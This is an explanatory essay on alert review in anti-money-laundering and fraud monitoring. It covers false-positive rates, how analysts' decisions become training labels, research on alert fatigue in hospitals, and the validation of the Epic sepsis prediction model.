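A money-laundering analyst has to judge whether money comes from crime, and can't settle that by phoning a cardholder. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes the usual process at large banks, based on 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, law enforcement officials and others. Most banks feed transactions into monitoring software in daily, weekly or monthly batches, so the money has usually moved before an alert appears. The software mostly applies rules, such as one that flags several payments adding up to a round figure. Some systems also check whether customers are behaving differently from before, or from similar customers.

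A rule might raise an alert when a café's account receives nine cash deposits of about $9,500 in a month. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, banks must generally report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so a series just below that amount may mean that somebody is avoiding the report.

At a large bank the alert can pass through three levels of review:

- A Level 1 analyst opens the customer's file and removes obvious false alarms. If the café has banked similar takings for years, the analyst may close the alert here.
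- A Level 2 analyst looks for real grounds for concern, and may ask the café or another bank for information.
- A Level 3 investigator searches a wider range of internal and outside data. The investigator can close the case, ask the team that vets customers to review the café, or recommend a suspicious activity report.

The bank's reporting officer sends the report to a national financial intelligence unit. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to GAO, American banks generally have to report any suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, so a large payment fraud can lead to a report too. The form has room for named suspects, categories of suspicious activity, a written narrative and an attachment, according to Verafin (2020), a software vendor that summarised a FinCEN notice. Investigators also have to document a decision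 not to file.

The bank doesn't need to prove a crime to file a report. Redhead found that some institutions look for a "smoking gun" while others report any pattern consistent with suspicion. Banks under pressure from regulators tend to report too much, because missing a launderer will cause them more trouble than filing an unnecessary report. One bank might therefore report the café while another closes the alert on the same nine deposits.

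### Time, volume and staff

FinCEN estimates that one report takes 1.98 hours of work. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, used a survey to estimate 21.41 hours, more than ten times as long, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*.

Much of the gap exists because each side counts different work. FinCEN divides the process into six stages: maintaining the monitoring system, reviewing alerts, turning alerts into cases, reviewing cases, documenting the decision and filing. Its cost estimates cover only the last three, as Money Laundering News' *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden* points out. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) asked banks to divide the hours their reporting staff worked in a year by the number of reports they filed. The result includes time spent on alerts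 that staff closed without filing a report, so it, like FinCEN's figure, covers more than writing the report.

The institute's earlier survey, *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), gives the best available count of alerts. American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* lists the survey's main results. In 2017 the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. If that ratio still held in 2024, the 21.41 hours per report would average about 50 minutes per alert, including both quick dismissals and full investigations.

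The same banks employed more than 14,000 people on money-laundering compliance, at a cost of about $2.4 billion. This averages about 1,100 alerts per person per year, but many of those people did other compliance work, so the ones who reviewed alerts must have handled far more. Redhead reports that the first two levels have the largest teams, often staffed by new graduates in countries with lower wages. Level 3 investigators may come from the police, the military or intelligence. One specialist at a software vendor told him that over 90% of the cost of an alert comes from handling it.

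FinCEN estimated that its last three stages take 5.4 million hours and cost $206 million a year nationwide, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to Update Methodology for Calculating Regulatory Burden of SARs* (2020). The ABA Banking Journal puts the number of reports at 4.7 million for the 2024 fiscal year, including 2.6 million from banks and other deposit-taking institutions. At 25 alerts per report, those 2.6 million would imply about 65 million alerts, though smaller institutions may have quite different ratios.

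Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software to teams working against financial crime, estimates that false positives take up about 27% of those teams' hours (cited in Sharma 2026, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*). That is surprisingly low compared with the numbers above, but it could still be compatible with most alerts being false, because analysts can close many false alerts quickly and the teams have other duties. Because the estimate comes from a vendor, a bank should measure its own hours before using the figure to justify a purchase.

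### Where the 90% figure comes from

People who sell monitoring software often say that 90% or more of money-laundering alerts are false. *State Of False Positives In AML Screening* (Rees, 2026), a page on a vendor's site, gives a range of 85% to 95%. An older post on another vendor's site, Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, gives 90% to 95% and credits a report by the consultancy PwC. Redhead lists four sources for such estimates. The oldest, a September 2010 PwC paper on tuning monitoring systems, is probably the report Furst credits. The other three come from EY, Bain and McKinsey, which, like PwC, sell advice to banks.

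A process diagram by PwC (2019) shows that when an analyst considers an alert not suspicious, the bank treats it as a false positive and does no further work on it. So the percentage is the share of alerts that analysts closed. Banks call this the "false positive rate", but it is 100% minus the PPV, calculated as if the analysts' decisions were always correct. If the café's owner was laundering money and the analyst closed the alert, the bank would count that as a false positive too.

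The Bank Policy Institute's survey has firmer numbers because it counts both alerts and reports. About 96% of the alerts led to no report. The ratio is rough, because one report can cover several alerts and some reports start with a tip from branch staff instead of an alert. The institute also wants lighter reporting rules, and a high share of wasted alerts supports its argument.

Redhead's interviewees most often estimated that 80–90% of alerts were false, and said that 2–10% led to a report, though two had seen 20–30%. An EY survey that Redhead cites found that 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a report, compared with 0.2% in capital markets. Tips from branch staff led to a report much more often than software alerts did, an estimated 50–60% of the time, presumably because a cashier has already asked whether the customer's behaviour makes sense.

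So analysts probably close about nine in ten alerts from conventional monitoring systems. Nobody knows how many of the closed alerts involved real launderers, and the reports analysts file aren't confirmed crimes. The Bank Policy Institute found that only about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement, which would be roughly 26,000 reports from 16 million alerts. The other reports may still be useful, because police may lack the time to pursue a good report or may need it years later.

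A similar share of payments in the online merchant's review band, 85%, was legitimate. This figure is more reliable because cardholders dispute payments they did not make.

### Does machine learning reduce the alerts?

Banks have started using machine learning to tune their rules and to rank the alerts those rules raise. Before-and-after measurements are scarce. Redhead's summary says new technology, better tuning and internal feedback have "reportedly" helped to reduce low-value alerts, but it is weak support for a large investment because it doesn't give the size of the reduction or say who measured it.

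A bank can halve its alerts by raising a threshold, so a fall in alerts would not be enough to show an improvement. The bank also has to find out what it now misses. Redhead describes below-the-line testing, in which staff examine transactions that fall just short of the threshold. Suppose a new model removes 1,000 alerts a month. Investigators check 200 of them at random and find 4 that deserve a report. The bank can then estimate that the change loses about 20 useful alerts a month, and decide whether the time saved is worth that loss.

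Banks are well placed to make such comparisons because regulators require continuous monitoring. A bank has to keep the old system running while it builds the new one, and both can process the same transactions. But Redhead notes that if the new system finds suspicious patterns the old one missed, the bank may have to search years of past transactions for them. That risk gives banks a reason to be cautious about replacing a system, and perhaps about publishing how the old one performed.

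### The decision becomes a training label

Analysts' decisions on payments can also help train the next version of the model. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, separated investigators' prompt labels from the delayed labels on all other payments. In a later paper, which appeared in print in 2018, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues developed this into the alert-feedback model that much later research follows. In this model, the classifier selects the payments that investigators see, and the investigators' answers then help train the classifier. The researchers tested this approach on more than 75 million card payments made over three years.

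The prompt labels are recent but few, and they cover only payments that already looked risky. The late labels cover nearly everything but describe last week's fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2018 paper on the same kind of system, trains a separate classifier on each and combines their estimates with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *w* × (feedback classifier) + (1 − *w*) × (delayed classifier)

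If thieves adopt a new trick today, the feedback classifier might put a payment's fraud probability at 40%, while the delayed classifier, which was trained on older payments, puts it at 4%. With *w* at 0.5, the combined score is 22%, which might be enough for an alert. A high *w* lets the system react quickly but also makes it more sensitive to investigators' mistakes.

*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume that investigators label every payment correctly. When Jesus and colleagues gave the merchant's three analysts the same small set of payments, without showing them the model's score, the analysts agreed with one another only 77% of the time. The label on a borderline payment therefore depends partly on which analyst reviews it.

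### How a wrong dismissal silences the model

A few wrong labels can switch off useful alerts. As a simplified example, suppose a bank reviews payments with an estimated fraud probability above 5%, and its model estimates that probability for each type of payment from past labels. Thieves start using stolen cards to buy gift cards at petrol stations. On the first day, 40 such purchases raise alerts, and 4 are fraudulent.

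If the analysts catch all four frauds among the 40 purchases, the model's estimate is 4 in 40, or 10%, and these purchases keep raising alerts. If the analysts wrongly dismiss three of them, the estimate falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%, and the alerts stop. At the same daily volume, 400 purchases, including 40 frauds, go through without review over the next ten days. The analysts can't correct their mistake during that time because they no longer see any purchases of this type.

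Cardholders' complaints can correct the estimate, but slowly. Nguyen and colleagues found that the bank they studied blocked a large majority of defrauded cards within a week to ten days, and most research assumes a delay of that length. If every victim complains, the estimate returns to 10% and the alerts resume. But some people rarely read their card statements. If only a third of the victims of the missed frauds complained, the estimate would stay below 5% and the model would still raise no alerts for these payments, even though 10% of them are fraudulent.

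A few bad labels would rarely stop a real classifier from flagging a whole category of payments, because it combines many details of each one. They would still make it flag that category less often, though, and money laundering usually has no victim to report the missed cases. One investigator told Redhead that fraud has a feedback loop because the customer rings up, but "launderers don't leave a calling card". Banks also get little feedback from the authorities on the reports they file. A model trained on closed alerts and filed reports will learn to predict what analysts do, including any habit of closing certain alerts too readily.

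### Payments whose outcome nobody sees

Wrong rejections are harder to find than wrong dismissals, because nobody disputes a blocked payment. Leitão and colleagues call this gap in the data the selective labels problem, a term from earlier work. They note that lenders face it too, since they never see whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Analysts at a shop that can block purchases might reject 12 of the same 40 gift-card purchases, including all 4 frauds and 8 honest purchases. If the shop labels all 12 as fraud, the model's estimate of the fraud rate for such purchases rises to 30%, three times the true rate. The shop may then start rejecting these purchases automatically, so no honest purchase can go through and show that the estimate is wrong. The shop may even take the high number of rejections as a sign that the model is working well.

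The error rate in this example is plausible. When the merchant's analysts judged past payments with known outcomes and could see the model's score, only 42% of the payments they rejected were fraudulent. In live work, the merchant would not find out that the other 58% were legitimate unless the customers complained.

Leaving rejected payments out of the training data avoids the false labels, but then the model learns nothing from the most suspicious cases. Leitão and colleagues mention two partial solutions. A shop can label a rejected payment as fraud when several experts agree, although they can all make the same mistake. It can also compare analysts without knowing which rejected payments were fraudulent. If two analysts handle similar payments, the one who rejects fewer and lets less fraud through is doing better.

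A shop could get more reliable labels by approving a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise reject. If 42% of those payments are fraudulent, a sample of 100 would let through about 42 frauds, so the shop would have to decide how much it is willing to pay for the information. Limiting the sample to cheap orders would reduce the cost, but the shop would then learn little about expensive ones.

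## What alert fatigue is and what causes it

People use the term "alert fatigue" when analysts close alerts for any of several reasons. An analyst may have run out of time, stopped noticing a familiar message, or correctly worked out that this kind of alert is usually wrong. These causes need different remedies, and a bank that trains its model on analysts' decisions needs to know why they close so many alerts.

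Most of the research comes from hospitals and concerns pop-up messages that simple rules trigger when a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record. These rules are cruder than a classifier, but doctors face the same problem of picking out the few messages that matter.

### Overload, desensitisation and learned discount

Overload means having too many alerts to review in the time available. An overloaded reviewer would judge the same alert well if it arrived alone, so performance should recover as soon as the load falls.

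Desensitisation means that reviewers respond less to alerts after seeing them repeatedly. It can happen even when reviewers have plenty of time and the alerts are right as often as before. A break, or a change in how the alert looks, should bring back some of the response.

A learned discount is a judgment about the source of the alerts. A reviewer who has seen 60 false alerts of one kind reasonably expects the next to be false too, and asks for stronger evidence before confirming it. A better model should change that expectation once the reviewer has had time to notice the improvement, but a lighter workload or a new colour scheme should not.

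### How much evidence a reviewer should require

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, makes the learned discount exact. Suppose a reviewer looks at an alert and finds some evidence, such as a new delivery address. The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more common that evidence is among true alerts than among false ones. If *p* is the PPV of the alerts, Bayes' rule gives:

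odds that the alert is true = LR × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If a wrong confirmation and a wrong dismissal cost the same, the reviewer should confirm when these odds are better than even, which means when:

LR > (1 − *p*) / *p*

The likelihood ratio needed to confirm an alert is 1 at a PPV of 50% and 49 at a PPV of 2%. Suppose a new address is five times as common among frauds as among honest orders. That is enough to confirm an alert at a PPV of 50%, but at 2% an alert with a new address has only a 9% chance of being true. Unequal costs change both thresholds by the same factor, so the required ratio is still 49 times as high at 2%.

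Signal detection theory separates two properties of a reviewer. Discriminability (*d*′) is the difference in average strength of evidence between true and false alerts, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the reviewer confirms an alert. Overload and desensitisation should mainly reduce *d*′, because the reviewer takes in less of each case. Learning to discount alerts instead changes the criterion.

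The table shows what an ideal reviewer would do if the evidence followed normal distributions with equal spread.

| *d*′ | PPV | Cost of a miss relative to a wrong confirmation | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 1 | 17% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 49 | 84% | 16% | 83% |
| 1 | 2% | 49 | 69% | 31% | 68% |

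If 2% of alerts are true and a miss is as harmful as a false confirmation, a fully attentive reviewer overrides 99.5% of alerts and misses most of the true ones, so telling the reviewer to concentrate would not help. If a miss is 49 times as harmful, the same reviewer should override only 83%. Exhaustion might then halve *d*′, the reviewer's ability to tell true alerts from false ones, to 1. The reviewer would miss more true alerts, but the override rate would fall to 68%, so a lower override rate does not always mean better reviewing.

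### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

People respond less to alarms that have often been false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) summarises human-factors research in which false alarms reduced responses to later alarms and sometimes harmed performance on the task that the alarms interrupted.

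One proposed explanation is probability matching, in which the share of alarms people respond to roughly matches the share that usually turn out to be real. People learn to do this from experience, but it is a poor strategy. If 20% of alarms are real and a person can't tell which, responding to a random 20% gives the right response 68% of the time, while ignoring every alarm gives it 80% of the time. If missing a real alarm is far worse than checking a false one, the person should respond to all of them.

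*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some deliberately disabled them. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue that such alarms should be treated separately from decision-support alerts, partly because they call for different responses. A nurse can dismiss a decision-support alert by choosing a reason from a menu but can't silence a monitor that way, so figures for one type of alert are a poor guide to the other.

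### Missing what is rare

Rarity also makes people miss targets when no alarm is involved, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for targets in a series of displays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

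The relevant frequency for someone reviewing alerts is the queue's PPV, so a classifier that raises the share of true cases from a base rate of 0.1% to a PPV of 7.4%, as in the earlier worked example, should reduce the effect. But a particular kind of case can still be very rare within the queue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst who sees familiar frauds every day could plausibly miss a new kind for the same reason.

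*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether working radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal worklist of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 added cases in one session, knowing that they were in a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the session, where half the cases had cancer. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in routine work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be chance.

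Of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, seven of them were found by all six radiologists in the later session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one, so the cancers were visible. But the two conditions differed in setting as well as prevalence, because the routine work took place in a clinic with real patients and the later session in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues could not raise prevalence to 50% in a clinic without everybody noticing. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would make it harder to attribute the misses to the difference in setting.

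Converting these error rates into signal detection terms gives a *d*′ of about 1.4 in routine work and 1.8 in the session, with the criterion about 0.4 standard deviations stricter in routine work. With only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in *d*′ could easily be due to chance. An ideal reviewer who gave misses and false alarms the same relative weight in both settings would have moved the criterion by roughly 3 standard deviations between prevalences of 50% and 1%. The radiologists moved it much less, which is fortunate for patients if they treat a missed cancer as equally serious in both settings.

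In the laboratory, the criterion accounts for most of the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding and adds that people may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. A learned discount could therefore also reduce *d*′, because a reviewer who stops early sees less of the evidence.

Feedback also seems to make people more reluctant to report rare targets. In recent experiments on road hazards and on blast cells (immature blood cells), this shift occurred when people learned after each case whether they had been right, and largely disappeared without feedback. After a long run of confirmed negatives, people probably come to expect another. Fraud analysts get more regular feedback than money-laundering analysts, so they might be more prone to the shift, but that is a guess based on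 experiments with pictures.

### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Ancker and colleagues report that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts in earlier studies. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) includes elevated override rates in its definition of alert fatigue. Under that definition, a high override rate counts as fatigue even if the doctors were right to override the alerts.

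At a large hospital in Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, looked for reasons in the patients' records. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70% of alerts, the patient had already taken the prescribed drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. It is often sensible to override an alert about a drug that the patient has taken since the allergy was recorded.

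But the prescribers also overrode 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no record of having had the drug, and 98.5% of those involving potentially life-threatening reactions. The rates would probably differ more if the prescribers had weighed each alert. Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert to be false and pick a meaningless reason to get past it. Most of the overrides may have been right even if the prescribers made them without thinking.

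Three other measures would help to tell fatigue from good judgment:

- **Appropriateness of overrides.** Experts examine the records and judge whether each override was right. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of this kind on drug interactions, in which inappropriate overrides were linked to only one factor, the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. That supports overload better than any override rate could.
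- **Response time.** Computer logs make this cheap to collect, but a two-second dismissal can mean inattention or quick recognition, and a long pause can mean care or confusion. It would be more informative to compare times on true and false alerts. If a reviewer used to spend longer on the true ones and no longer does, they have probably stopped reading.
- **Sensitivity on cases of known truth.** A manager adds old cases with confirmed outcomes to the queue and checks whether reviewers catch fewer of the true ones as their exposure to alerts grows.

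The last of these is the most direct. Evans and colleagues suggest turning their method into a routine audit, and airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. The audit should insert false alerts as well as true ones. A reviewer who starts confirming fewer of both has probably raised the criterion, while one who confirms fewer true alerts and more false ones has become worse at telling them apart.

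### Repeated reminders and interrupted doctors

Ancker and colleagues compared overload with desensitisation as causes of alert fatigue in 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. They analysed about 1.27 million reminders, for example to vaccinate a patient, and 326,000 drug alerts from January 2010 to June 2013. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

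In one observational study, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each extra reminder they got per visit. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding a fourth would reduce the total number accepted. But clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

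Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. This is weak evidence against overload as a cause of alert fatigue, because annual visits measure how much a clinician works, and a part-time doctor with few visits per year can still be rushed all day. The study had no data on time pressure.

Repetition had a clearer effect. Acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as a cause of overload, but clinicians learning to discount reminders would explain the result at least as well, since a repeat often contains nothing new. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.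 They may have made up their minds about the patient at the first reminder, or formed a habit.

There is little evidence for or against desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six newly introduced reminders. Responses to one peaked early and then fell, but it was for flu vaccination, which many patients had already had elsewhere by late in the season. In an earlier study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to rule out a similar decline.

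For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some doctors failed to notice alerts, some recognised them by their layout and dismissed them without reading them properly, and some found them tiring because they took effort to understand. Doctors who dismissed alerts by reflex often did not feel fatigued.

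The doctors complained about irrelevant or repetitive alerts and about several arriving at once, on top of pagers, phone calls and messages. They rarely blamed the total number of alerts alone. Some had become more careful after making a mistake but then went back to clicking through alerts, which sounds like desensitisation. Others learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues, so a new doctor can pick up the habit before seeing many false alerts. All the alerts probably came from fixed rules, and Newton and colleagues did not observe the doctors at work. They warn that people may have the opposite problem with accurate AI alerts and accept them too readily, which is a form of automation bias.

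### What the remedies cost in missed cases

Removing low-value alerts is the simplest remedy. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. For example, if pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will still override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%.

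In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) looked for effects on prescribing at a Japanese university hospital. Of the physicians who answered a survey, 81% said there were too many alerts, and 55% said they sometimes dismissed one without examining it. The hospital removed its warnings about powerful drugs and about prescriptions of seven or more drugs, which together had caused about 13,000 interruptions a month.

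Takizawa and colleagues conclude that the change did not significantly alter prescribing. But the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, and that rise was statistically significant in their own test. The warning may have deterred a few such prescriptions. Prescribing of powerful drugs did not increase, and the hospital saw no harm to patients from the change, although a single hospital could easily miss a rare harm. The study measured prescription rates, so it is not known whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

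Suppressing repeats would remove about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in Ancker and colleagues' data. But clinicians accepted 12% of the repeats of reminders they had first overridden, and they would have missed these if the repeats had been hidden. The equivalent figure for drug alerts was one in a thousand, though clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that acceptance is a poor guide to which ones mattered.

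Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts because the patient had tolerated the drug before. The lower figure is much safer, since the higher one also includes patients who had the drug only before anyone recorded the allergy, and that dose may have caused the reaction in some of them. Masud and colleagues did not test suppression, so the number of allergic reactions it would fail to prevent is unknown.

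Tiering interrupts doctors only for the most dangerous alerts and shows the others less intrusively. The drawback is that doctors can miss true alerts in the lower tiers. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they assumed an alert was unimportant if it was easy to dismiss, and they most often failed to notice non-interruptive alerts. Alruwaili and colleagues cite a multicentre study in which kidney-related drug alerts tailored to the patient led to fewer inappropriate overrides than standard alerts. They still want trials at several hospitals with harm from drugs as the main outcome, because a fall in overrides does not show how many patients are harmed despite a quieter alert.

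Another approach makes true cases less rare by adding known ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either scattered or in a block, improved detection in the real ones without increasing false alarms. When the students later searched for two different letters, detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. A bank that inserted only old account takeovers might therefore help its analysts spot account takeovers but do little to help them spot other kinds of fraud.

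*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting fake targets in a simulation of breast screening helped participants find more of the real ones, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. At that rate, a real programme would recall one in five healthy women.

### What carries over to fraud analysts

There is very little direct evidence on alert fatigue among fraud analysts. Most claims come from companies that sell monitoring software. They usually cite an override rate of 90% or more, but that rate would be just as high for careful analysts who receive poor alerts as for exhausted analysts.

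The likelihood-ratio formula also applies to fraud detection, because it depends only on PPV and costs. With equal costs, an analyst at the online merchant, where 15% of reviewed payments were fraudulent, would need evidence about 6 times as common among frauds as among honest payments. If 4% of money-laundering alerts deserve a report, the evidence would need to be 24 times as common among those alerts as among the rest. The finding on repeats probably applies too. An analyst who sees the same café flagged every month for the same deposits has good reason to expect another false alert.

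The effect sizes found in hospitals do not carry over to fraud detection. A pop-up interrupts a doctor doing other work, whereas a fraud analyst's job is to review alerts and record a decision on each one. An overloaded fraud team is therefore more likely to fall behind or rush its reviews than to ignore alerts. Mammography is a closer match because readers also work through a list of cases, but they search images, while analysts mostly compare written details.

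A bank could measure the effect on its own analysts by having them review old payments whose outcomes are known. It would need about 290 known frauds in a period with few false alerts and another 290 in a period with many to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If it included an equal number of honest payments and each review took a minute, the test would take about 19 hours of analysts' time. The bank should spread the cases over several months, as Evans and colleagues did, because a sudden increase in frauds could make the analysts more alert and hide the decline.

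## Sepsis and deterioration alerts on hospital wards

Besides rule-based pop-ups, many hospitals use models that recalculate each patient's risk throughout the stay and alert staff when the risk is high. The best-studied models predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

### From a score to a treatment

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic-records company Epic Systems, uses data in the patient's record to calculate a score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a nurse or doctor gets an alert when a patient's score passes it. The clinician examines the patient and may order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a lactate test to look for signs of poor circulation, and antibiotics and fluids. General deterioration models work the same way but predict events such as cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer to intensive care.

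Antibiotics and fluids help more when patients get them early, so a sepsis alert is useful only if it gets a patient treated sooner. A correct alert can fail to do this if nobody acts on it or if the doctor has already started treatment.

### The 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version of the model at the University of Michigan, when hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and 2,552 of the stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of septic stays it flagged, was therefore 33%, and its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged stays that were septic, was 12%.

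Hospital studies often turn PPV into the number needed to evaluate, which is 1 divided by the PPV. Here it was about 8, so clinicians would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Even that figure overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors gave timely antibiotics anyway to all but 183 of the 843 septic patients it flagged. If the alert could help only those 183, clinicians would have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one who might benefit.

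According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives. The model already missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have flagged fewer patients. Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65, close to the 0.63 in Michigan.

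### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The patient's score passes the alert threshold at 11:00, partly because the antibiotic order is one of the model's inputs. At 13:00 a blood test shows organ damage, so the patient now meets the formal definition of sepsis. A validation study would count this alert as correct and two hours early, although it came an hour after the doctor had acted.

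Computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspects that some of the Epic model's data reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). A comment article, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, gives the model's accuracy as 87% over the whole stay, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures seem to be AUCs, in which case 53% is little better than chance.

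### What has changed since

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a different kind of model from the original, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it addresses earlier concerns, including the use of antibiotics as inputs. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

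The second version did better than the first at all four health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the first version. Its AUC was 0.82–0.92, and fell only to 0.80–0.90 when the researchers used just the scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. So the second version seems to depend much less on what doctors have already noticed.

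However, clinicians saw the alerts during the study, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order a culture will always come before the order. This could have exaggerated how much earlier than doctors the model detected sepsis. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

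### Hundreds of scores for one patient

A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day. If each score had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a false alert, 9% of healthy patients would have at least one false alert in a day and 32% would in four days. In reality, a patient's successive scores are similar, so false alerts are concentrated in fewer patients, but a patient whose score stays high can set off repeated alerts.

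The number needed to evaluate therefore depends on how far ahead the alert is meant to predict sepsis. The table gives Wong and colleagues' 2026 results for the second version, at thresholds that detected 60% of patients with sepsis. In the last three columns, every score above the threshold counts as an alert.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | PPV, counting each patient once | Alerts per case within 4 hours | Within 12 hours | During the stay |
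|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 13% | 69 | 35 | 8 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 26% | 60 | 26 | 4 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 25% | 24 | 22 | 7 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 20% | 43 | 21 | 4 |

A nurse at Michigan deciding whom to add to a watchlist would find one true case in every eight alerts, while a doctor looking for patients who will develop sepsis within four hours would find one in every 69.

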